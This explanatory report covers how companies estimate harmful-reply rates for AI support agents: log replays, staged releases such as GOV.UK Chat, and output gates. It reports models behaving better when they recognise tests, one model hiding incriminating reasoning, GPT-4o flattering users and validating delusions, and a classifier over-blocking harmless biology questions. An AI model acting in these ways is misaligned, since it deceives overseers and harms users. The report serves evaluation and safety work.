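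**forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ real rate)**

The first two rates come from the simulation. Their ratio shows the effect of using old conversations, and the second ratio shows the effect of the simulated environment. The two effects can partly cancel out.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the production system, and say they have since fixed this. The fix is encouraging, but it does not show that old conversations will predict new ones after a bigger change. For example, if the retailer lets its agent issue refunds for the first time, customers will start asking for things that do not appear in its logs.

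Before releasing a new agent, the retailer can check for environment errors by replaying its current agent and comparing the results with that agent's real replies. This is useful because the simulation can make similar errors for both agents. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, but its real rate was 56.0, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a similar proportion. Predictions of whether a rate will rise or fall are based on comparing two simulated rates, so an error that affects both models equally cancels out.

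Conversations from the most recent weeks may also work better than a longer history. Williams and colleagues found that a category's rate often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain some of this.

### Replaying agents that use tools

When replaying conversations, the retailer has to replace the live tools, as it does with simulated customers. Live tools could issue real refunds or show that an order has arrived since the customer complained about it.

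OpenAI faced the same problem with its coding agents. For a separate test on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked a GPT-5.4 model to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when it had all of it. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a copy of each order's record from the time of the original conversation.

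Conversations that seem realistic to a language model don't necessarily give accurate failure rates, but there is also some direct evidence that replays can. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

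Each replay covers only one reply. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. A support agent might be different, because some of its errors appear only after a customer objects to its previous reply. Simulated customers are better suited to finding those errors.

A replay also measures the agent without its output gate, unless the company adds the gate to the simulation. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.5 system card that the rates it forecasts this way describe the model alone, and that it expects lower rates with its other safeguards in place.

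### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would with customers. A clean run can therefore be misleading no matter how many tests it contains.

Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's conversations to a separate instance of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The second instance labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and between 99% and 100% of conventional tests.

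They also monitored the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. This reasoning covered how someone would grade or oversee the model 0.12% of the time in real conversations, 0.08% in replayed ones, and 62% in tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly works against its developers. Another model rated, from 0 to 100, how much the reasoning about grading or oversight affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in production.

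These results are good evidence that replayed conversations look real to GPT-5.2. They are less informative about other ways of testing a support agent, because the conventional tests were mostly coding tasks, maths problems and staged dilemmas. The model often recognised these as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question. The retailer could run the same check by mixing simulated customers with real ones and asking a model to tell them apart. A simulated customer who gives a name, email address and order number in the first message might be easy to spot.

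Mentions of being tested were also slightly less common in GPT-5.2's replays than in its real use. A reader of the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect a test, even in real use. If so, a simulation in which every tool works perfectly would lack an important source of that suspicion.

A model's written reasoning may become a less reliable sign of what it is aware of. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

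### What a company with few logs can do

A company launching its first agent has no conversations with an earlier version to replay. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, so the team also graded the dishonest behaviours without it. The average error in those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

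The retailer could use WildChat to compare two models on general faults such as harassment or invented facts, but it would probably learn little about the mistakes they make with its returns policy. The published forecast errors were measured by using one set of general chats to predict another, so forecasts for a shop would probably be less accurate.

Transcripts of customers talking to human employees may be more useful. The retailer can cut each one off after a customer's message and let the agent write the next reply. If it has 2,000 transcripts and finds no harmful replies, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 0.15%, or 1,500 a month. Generating ten replies to each message would show how much the agent's answers vary, but it would not test questions that the 2,000 customers never asked.

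### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Even a very large sample can miss rare failures. After the release of GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. For any one kind that the audit was certain to detect, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about 1 in 230,000. Williams and colleagues claim a bound of only about 1 in 35,000, because they assume the audit needs ten examples to detect a new behaviour and they allow for up to ten such behaviours.

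It is uncertain whether ten examples are enough. The main evidence is that the audit picked up calculator hacking when run retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common in the model. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Measuring a rare failure precisely takes even more tests than ruling it out. A company would need about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make failures more common during testing and then correct the estimate for the increase.

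Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how often testing a request only once can miss harmful answers. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. For another model, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer to one request from 0.02% to 45%.

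To measure such chances cheaply, they altered a model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sampled replies from that, and weighted each harmful reply:

**weight = probability of the reply from the real model ÷ probability from the unsafe version**

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to produce a particular harmful reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all sampled replies estimates the real failure rate. With this technique, called importance sampling, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

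Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rare failure rates by reversing the change that safety training made to a model, and exaggerating the reversal until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate in the altered model and extrapolate back to the trained one. With about 1,000 graded runs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method cannot discover new failures, because someone has to specify the failure in advance.

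Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest test questions. They estimate each question's chance of producing a harmful answer, then fit a curve to the ten highest chances to predict the highest chance among many more questions. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest chance among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving dangerous instructions. The method assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, which may not hold once attackers adapt.

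Most retailers could not use the methods of Angell and colleagues or Reichherzer and colleagues, which require access to a model's internals or its full word-by-word probabilities. Jones and colleagues' method can work from repeated answers alone, but they sampled 100 to 500 answers per question to do so.

The method developed by Kim, Gu and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It identifies which variants of a question tend to cause failures, tests those more often, and weights the results to match how often each variant actually occurs. In the best case, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. The experiments used maths problems with known answers, but some questions a shop handles also have known answers, such as whether an order is still within its returns period.

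Suppose 1% of returns questions involve gifts, and the retailer suspects that the agent handles them badly. It runs 5,000 tests on gifts and 5,000 on other returns. The agent gets 100 of the gift questions wrong, a 2% failure rate that adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. It makes no mistakes on the other returns, but 5,000 clean tests only put an upper bound of 0.06% on that failure rate. The retailer has a good estimate of the weakness it suspected, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about questions where it expected no trouble.

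## Staged release and what small pilots can detect

Some harmful replies come from questions that no tester thought to ask. A staged release lets real customers ask these questions while few people see the answers. Companies usually release a new version to their own staff first, then to invited outside users in a pilot, then to a small share of ordinary customers, and finally to everyone.

### What each stage can show

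Staff who test the agent rarely act on its answers, so a mistake does little harm. They know the company's policies, so they can spot a wrong answer that a customer would believe, but they also don't ask questions the way customers do. Pilot users bring real problems, but they have volunteered for an experiment and may be more patient than most customers.

A limited release avoids this bias if the company picks the customers at random. The company should assign each customer, rather than each reply, to a version, so that nobody changes versions halfway through a conversation. It should also measure the old version over the same days, because customers ask different things in the week before Christmas and the week after.

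Before each stage, the company needs to decide what result will let it move on. "No significant increase in harmful replies" is a poor rule, because a small trial will usually miss a real increase. A better rule sets a limit on the harmful rate and passes the version only if the data rule out anything higher. Suppose the retailer will accept a harmful rate of at most 0.2%. If it finds 10 harmful replies in 10,000, the 95% interval goes up to about 0.18% and the version passes. If it finds 12, the interval goes up to about 0.21% and the version fails. This rule is strict enough that a version with a true rate of 0.1% would fail about 30% of the time and need a longer trial.

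The company also needs to be able to roll back, or return customers to the previous version, which requires a working copy of that whole version, including its instructions, documents and tools. A rollback doesn't reverse refunds or promises the new version has already made. It also needs to be quick. The retailer sends about 33,000 replies a day, so after a full release at a harmful rate of 0.2%, about 67 harmful replies reach customers each day until the rollback is complete.

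### How many replies it takes to detect a change

Suppose a new version doubles the retailer's harmful rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The retailer gives it 1% of traffic, as DoorDash did in its live test, which is 10,000 replies a month. The number of replies needed to detect the change is

**n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²**

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For the retailer,

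**n = ((1.96 × 0.0316 + 0.84 × 0.0447) / 0.001)² ≈ 9,900**

This takes about a month at 1% of traffic. About 20 harmful replies reach customers in that time, compared with the 10 that the old version would have produced.

A small pilot has little chance of detecting the same change. In 3,000 replies, the retailer would expect six harmful ones from the new version and three from the old. But a version no worse than the old one would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so six would not be convincing evidence of a problem.

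Smaller changes take far longer to detect.

| New harmful rate | Replies needed | Time at 1% of traffic | Harmful replies received meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 9,900 | 1 month | 20 |
| 0.15% | 35,700 | 3.6 months | 54 |
| 0.11% | 807,000 | 6.7 years | 890 |

Rare types of harm are also hard to track. If dangerous advice makes up a tenth of the retailer's harmful replies, it occurs in 1 in 10,000 replies. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 99,000 replies, which a pilot on 1% of traffic would need ten months to collect.

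These figures apply if the retailer knows the old rate exactly and labels every reply correctly. If it has to estimate the old rate from an equally large sample, it needs about 23,500 replies from each version. At a minute per reply, labelling 9,900 replies takes 165 hours, about a month's work for one employee.

An LLM judge is cheaper, but its false alarms can hide a rise in harmful replies. Suppose the judge misses 30% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. When the harmful rate doubles, the share of replies the judge flags rises only from 1.07% to 1.14%. The retailer would need about 178,000 replies to detect that, or nearly 18 months at 1% of traffic. If employees check every flagged reply and discard the false alarms, about 14,200 replies are enough. Collecting them takes six weeks, and employees read only about 160 of them.

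Running the test every day and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5%, because each extra test could produce one. The retailer should either wait for the planned number of replies or use a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for repeated looks at the data.

Giving the new version a larger share of traffic speeds up detection. At 10% of traffic, it produces 9,900 replies in three days, and 20 of them are still expected to be harmful. But a larger share also exposes more customers to harm if the new version is much worse than expected. If one reply in 20 is harmful, customers receive about 17 harmful replies on the first day at 1% of traffic and about 170 at 10%. It therefore makes sense to start small and look for large faults first. If someone checks all of the roughly 333 replies from one day at 1% and finds none harmful,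 the rule of three puts the upper bound on the harmful rate at 0.9%. Even at that rate, a day at 10% would produce about 30 harmful replies.

### How GDS released GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using guidance from GOV.UK, the government's website. Its developer, the Government Digital Service (GDS), has published an unusually full account of its release.

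GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five early phases, each lasting a couple of weeks. The first three were internal and included a red-teaming exercise by staff from across government. GDS then tried the system with a dozen users and, after good results, invited 1,000 more. Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful. Experts who checked a sample of answers were less satisfied, and GDS concluded that accuracy was too low for a government site. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

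Before the next pilot, red teamers exposed problems that GDS did not think it could fix by changing the model's instructions. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record dated July 9, explains how the team chose an output gate in response. The team considered a separate model call for each rule, one call that checked all the rules, or a model trained for the job. Separate calls would have made it clearer which rule a reply had broken, but would have been slower and more expensive. The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, which had done well in testing and could be ready in time for the pilot.

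According to the record, false blocks need particular attention once the gate is live, while misses would also harm users but were "acceptable in a closed pilot". This is a reasonable way to use stages, because a gate that is good enough for invited users may not be good enough for the public. The company must therefore reassess the gate before each larger stage. By October 2025, GOV.UK Chat ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Users still saw an answer only after it had passed the gate, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of the system from DSIT, GDS's parent department.

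Two public pilots followed. In the first, which began in November 2024, GDS linked to the chatbot from 30 business pages, as ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports. The second, in the GOV.UK phone app, was limited to 2,000 users and four weeks, after which GDS would remove access. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results.

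| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |

The pilots were good at finding common problems. Users of the web version often phrased questions ambiguously, and some got no answer. GDS therefore let the chatbot ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. A few hundred conversations are enough to reveal a problem this common. A harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 questions had only about a 23% chance of appearing in the app pilot, and someone would still have had to notice it.

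The accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers rose from 76% at GDS's earliest benchmark to 90%. Experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false. GDS improved the search system, the instructions and the underlying models during this period, so the rise does not show how much any one change helped. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) lists six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and safety, and says each change had to improve at least one without making another worse. It does not give a minimum score for release.

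The improvement barely showed in user surveys. In the app pilot, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, compared with nearly 70% and just under 65% in the 2023 experiment. The app figures appear to come from 45 survey responses, so the 95% interval for the 73% runs from about 59% to 84%. The two surveys also had different users and questions. Still, a team that relied on satisfaction scores could have missed most of what its experts found.

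### What 508 failed jailbreaks show

During the two pilots, users tried 508 times to jailbreak the chatbot (trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response). GDS reports that its safeguards stopped every attempt. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the upper bound on the success rate by the rule of three would be 3/508, or about 0.6%.

Even this bound is too optimistic for a public release, because the attempts are not a random sample of future attacks. One user may have sent many versions of the same trick, so the 508 attempts may contain far fewer independent tests. A public launch can also attract more skilled attackers than a pilot for people seeking government guidance. Attackers learn from failure, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it, so the success rate can jump without any change to the agent.

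The count also depends on GDS recognising the attempts. GDS might miss a successful attack disguised as an ordinary question, leaving it out of both the 508 attempts and the count of successes. DSIT says outside security testers found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail.

### From soft launch to full launch

On March 26, 2026, GDS made the chatbot available to everyone with the app, without publicity. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says this let the team observe real use and check that its safety measures worked. Over the next seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS says performance matched the recent pilot. It announced the full launch in the app on May 14. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), so only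 about 1.4% had tried the chatbot before the announcement. The soft launch therefore worked much like a limited release, except that the users selected themselves.

If the pilot figures held and all 15,000 questions were within scope, about 1,300 got an answer that fell short of GDS's accuracy standard. How much this matters depends on which answers they were.

Outside testers soon found errors. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that some answers on childcare and capital gains tax were misleading. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) describes one of these answers. Someone earning £99,000 asked whether a £1,000 rise would affect their tax-free childcare, and the chatbot reportedly said they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that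 level. People lose eligibility when their expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. Because adjusted net income can differ from salary, the chatbot needed to explain the limit and ask for more information.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British body that provides tax guidance, ran its own tests in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a good answer about tax on bank interest, but also two poor ones:

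- The chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.
- It told someone with a £33,000 pension that they would not have to repay their winter fuel payment. The rule depends on total taxable income, which might exceed the £35,000 limit if the person had other income.

The chatbot did add a warning to the second answer, but a reader could easily stop at the opening "No".

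The consumer organisation Which? found that one of the chatbot's answers for landlords was accurate but left out important rules. It also asked how to reduce inheritance tax. The chatbot refused twice, then said that its response had not met the content guidelines, which suggests that the output gate had stopped a draft. GDS designed the chatbot not to give advice, so this may have been intended, but someone looking for the published rules would still not have got them.

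As with red teaming, these hand-picked questions do not give an error rate for ordinary use. LITRG says its tests suggested a lower accuracy on tax than GDS's 90%, though its sample was much smaller. Both can be right, because if a quarter of questions are about tax, the chatbot could get 75% of those and 95% of the others right and still average 90%. Tax is among the topics people ask about most, and Which? warns that users who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may face a penalty.

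The errors also show the limits of concentrating on attackers. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a post about jailbreaking, assured people that they would not see harmful content in everyday use of the chatbot. That may be true of abusive content, but misleading tax answers can also be harmful, and the chatbot gave these in response to everyday questions. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental and described the risk of inaccuracy as small and unavoidable, although about one answer in ten falls short by GDS's latest published score.

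### The GPT-4o update that users liked

GDS's experts could recognise a bad answer by checking it against the official guidance. In April 2025, OpenAI relied more heavily on what users liked, and released a noticeably sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company first ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing it with the old one. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns,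 and the results suggested that people liked the new version.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a quick reversal came after many conversations.

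A limited release detects only the changes that its metrics record, however many people take part. OpenAI needed to know whether the new version's answers were good for people. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version.

The ratings were also a poor independent check because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the A/B test, OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings. If users tend to reward agreement, that bias would affect both the training and the test.

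Repeated A/B tests can have a similar effect even if no one trains the model on ratings. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares the process to reinforcement learning, in which a model changes in ways that earn more reward. If a company releases only the updates that keep users coming back, it is also selecting for that result, whatever each update was meant to do. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The New York Times, daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success.

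Praise from users can be a sign of harm. By March 2025, before the update, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than anything had before. The Decoder reports that the chatbot had been validating delusions and helping people try to contact ghosts.

The retailer could make the same mistake even if its agent doesn't flatter customers. Suppose a new version wrongly tells more customers that their warranty covers accidental damage. They are pleased, so they give higher ratings and fewer of them ask for a human. The complaints start weeks later, when the company rejects their claims, and by then the limited release may be over. The retailer would find the problem sooner by checking a random sample of replies, including highly rated ones, against the warranty terms.

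### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced on May 2, 2025 that problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality could now block a release, as other safety problems already could. Indirect measurements or testers' judgements could be enough to block one, even when an A/B test looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

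Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule its expert testers. The criticism is fair, but the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Testers who look at many releases will sometimes dislike one that turns out to be fine, so a company that lets any vague doubt stop a release will hold back some good updates. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had raised such false alarms. A doubt is more useful if it leads to a specific test. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of replies that felt off, looked for a pattern, and measured how often it appeared in the new and old versions.

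Companies can measure sycophancy in real conversations. Willison quotes results that Anthropic published in 2026 from a study of people asking its Claude models for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour was unusually common in two subjects, appearing in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A few hundred labelled conversations about relationships would be enough to detect a doubling of the 25% rate, so even a small pilot could find such a change if the company checked for it.

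## How an output gate decides whether a reply is sent

Even after a careful release, customers receive whatever an agent writes unless something checks each draft first. Suppose the retailer accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and a customer asks about headphones that arrived 45 days ago. The agent drafts this reply: "Yes, you can still return them for a full refund. We accept returns within 60 days of delivery." Both sentences are false. Whether an output gate stops this reply depends on the kind of check it runs and the information it has.

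| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The reply, sometimes with facts about the case | A match or a broken rule | Banned words, card numbers, conflicts with a policy that someone has turned into rules |
| Similarity to source text | The reply and the source documents | A score | Replies that stray from the documents |
| Trained classifier | The reply, often with the request | A label, such as "unsafe" | Abuse, dangerous instructions and other harms that appear in its training data |
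| LLM judge | The reply, a written standard and any evidence the company supplies | A verdict, often with reasons | Anything the standard describes, if the evidence is there |

### Fixed rules

The simplest rules check for banned words or patterns, such as the 16 digits of a card number. They are fast and consistent, but they can't reliably catch a false refund promise because it has no telltale wording.

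Rules can also check a reply against company policy. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes an Amazon cloud service that translates a conversation into logical statements and checks them against the company's policy rules. For the headphones, the translation might contain the premise "45 days since delivery" and the claim "eligible for a refund". A rule that refuses refunds after 30 days contradicts the claim, so the service returns "invalid" and identifies the rule. If the service doesn't have the delivery date, it can return "satisfiable", which means the claim is true in some circumstances and false in others.

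A "valid" result, which AWS describes as mathematically proven, covers only the parts of the reply that the service translated. If the agent also promises free collection and the rules don't mention collection, that promise goes unchecked. The translation can also be wrong, in which case the service proves something the agent didn't say.

### Similarity to source text

An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A gate can use these to compare a reply with the company's help articles and flag replies that don't resemble any of them. This check takes little compute, but it can miss a false reply that closely resembles a true one.

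In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set a combination of similarity measures to catch about 95% of ungrounded answers, then counted how many faithful answers it wrongly flagged. The combination flagged none when the ungrounded answers were answers to other questions. On three sets of errors written by language models, it wrongly flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the faithful answers. On the worst set, flagging 95% of all answers at random would have worked slightly better. On that same set, GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers but caught only 67% of the errors.

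Embedding models are especially poor at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They may therefore barely distinguish a 30-day returns period from a 60-day one.

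AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that separately scores how well the source text supports a reply (grounding) and how well the reply answers the customer's question (relevance). The relevance score can catch a true statement that answers a different question. The company using the agent sets a minimum for each score, such as 0.7. A higher minimum stops more ungrounded replies but also more good ones. The default version lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases.

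### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a request or a reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of hazard, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and also reports whether a reply is a refusal, according to *SalamahBench* (2026). Many companies can use the same classifier, because a threat is unsafe no matter who sends it. But a general classifier isn't trained on this retailer's returns period, so it would probably pass the polite, harmless-looking headphones reply.

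A company can also train a classifier on its own rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic does this for Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model. Anthropic writes down what the model may and may not help with, then creates data from those rules to train the classifier. The first version deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about health. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but does not publish a miss rate.

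### LLM judges

A company can change what an LLM judge checks by editing the judge's written standard. In OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a worked example for support agents, the judge receives the help articles, the conversation and the draft reply. It scores each sentence of the draft 0 or 1 for factual accuracy, relevance, policy compliance and fit with the conversation. To score a sentence 1 for accuracy, it must quote the supporting line from the articles. A sentence fails if any of its scores is 0.

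The judge can easily lack the evidence it needs. A sample verdict in its instructions gives full marks to a reply offering a refund because a shirt "was ordered in the last 30 days", although neither the article nor the conversation contains the order date. A judge with the retailer's returns article could catch the claim about 60 days, but it would also need the delivery date to establish that this customer isn't due a refund.

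OpenAI reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00, and concludes that the judge identifies hallucinations accurately. But its code calculates both figures for accurate replies. This means the judge passed every sentence from accurate replies, and 3% of the sentences it passed came from inaccurate ones. If 95% of all the sentences came from accurate replies, the judge would have passed more than half of those from inaccurate replies. Some of those sentences may have been correct, because the labels apply to whole replies.

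### What happens after a block

When the gate stops a reply, the customer still needs an answer. The agent can write a new draft. AWS recommends telling the model which claim failed and which rule it broke, checking the new draft, and limiting the process to two to five rounds. If the verdict depends on a missing fact, the agent can ask the customer for it.

Retries also give a false promise more chances to get through. Suppose the gate misses 2% of false promises and the agent words the same one five different ways. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Telling the model what was wrong with the rejected reply should make it less likely to repeat the promise.

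Another option is a canned refusal, a fixed message that replaces the draft. GDS considered whether GOV.UK Chat's message should say which rule the answer had failed. That would help an honest user rephrase the question, but it could help an attacker work out what to avoid.

The company can also reroute the request to another model. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers instead, and Anthropic shows the user a notice. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning outright rather than rerouting them. Rerouting makes sense when the danger comes from what the first model can do. It would do little to help the headphones customer, because a second model without the delivery date could make the same mistake.

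Finally, the company can hand the conversation to an employee. In ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, part of a system for company help desks, a request that triggers a sensitive-topic filter leads to a choice between opening a case with HR and speaking to a live agent. A handoff can also happen without a blocked reply. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate model looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs them to a more suitable service, such as a specialist phone line. In tests with trigger phrases, its precision and recall both exceeded 90%, though a recall just above 90% would still leave almost one in ten of these customers with the agent.

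Handoffs take up a lot of employees' time when a gate blocks many good replies. At a false-block rate of 1%, the retailer's employees would receive about 330 unnecessary handoffs a day.

### DoorDash's two-tier gate

The gate that Jia and colleagues described in September 2024, for DoorDash's courier support, combines a similarity check with an LLM judge. DoorDash had first tried a more sophisticated check, but it was slow and too expensive. The replacement works in two steps:

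1. Software compares the reply with one segment of the help articles after another. If the reply closely matches a segment, it passes.
2. If the match is poor, a language model receives the reply, the articles and the conversation. It checks whether the reply is grounded, fits the conversation and follows company policy.

If the reply fails the second check, Jia and colleagues favour handoff over a retry, because few replies are bad and each retry adds delay.

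The judge sees only the replies that the similarity check flags, which determines the error rates of the whole gate:

**miss rate = share of harmful replies not flagged + (share flagged × judge's miss rate on those)**

**false-block rate = share of acceptable replies flagged × judge's false-block rate on those**

Suppose the similarity check flags 70% of harmful replies and 20% of acceptable ones, and only flagged replies go to the judge. The judge misses 10% of the harmful replies it receives and wrongly fails 5% of the acceptable ones. The gate's false-block rate is only 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%, but its miss rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%. Even a perfect judge could not bring the miss rate below 30%. A stricter similarity check would catch more harmful replies, but it would also send more acceptable ones to the judge, and the gate would lose much of its cost advantage.

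The headphones reply shows this weakness. The returns article reads "We accept returns within 30 days of delivery", and the agent's second sentence differs from it by one number. The reply would probably count as a close match and be sent without going to the judge. If the agent had instead written "As a goodwill gesture, I've approved a special refund for you", no part of the article would match, so the reply would go to the judge, which would find no support for it and block it. The design is therefore better at catching promises that sound unlike the policy than promises that misquote it. DoorDash does not publish its similarity measure or threshold, so its gate may handle numbers better than this example suggests.

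Jia and colleagues report that the gate reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. DoorDash gives no baseline for either figure, or for the separate 90% reduction that Warne and colleagues later reported.

It also leaves out the number of replies examined and the number of problems found. These counts matter most for the 99% figure. If DoorDash found 100 severe problems without the gate and one with it, in equal amounts of traffic, the true reduction could plausibly be as small as 94%.

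The third gap is that DoorDash doesn't say how many good replies its gate blocked (false blocks). A gate that blocked 90% of replies at random would also reduce hallucinations by 90%. DoorDash's gate was surely more selective than that, since the company says it maintained a high level of automation.

The 90% figure also implies that the similarity check missed at most a tenth of the hallucinations. In Sinha's tests, similarity measures missed so few realistic errors only when they also flagged at least half of the good answers. DoorDash's task may have been easier, because many of its agent's early errors came from outdated information in the model's training data and so may have differed more from the articles.

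### Uber's lists of permitted and prohibited intents

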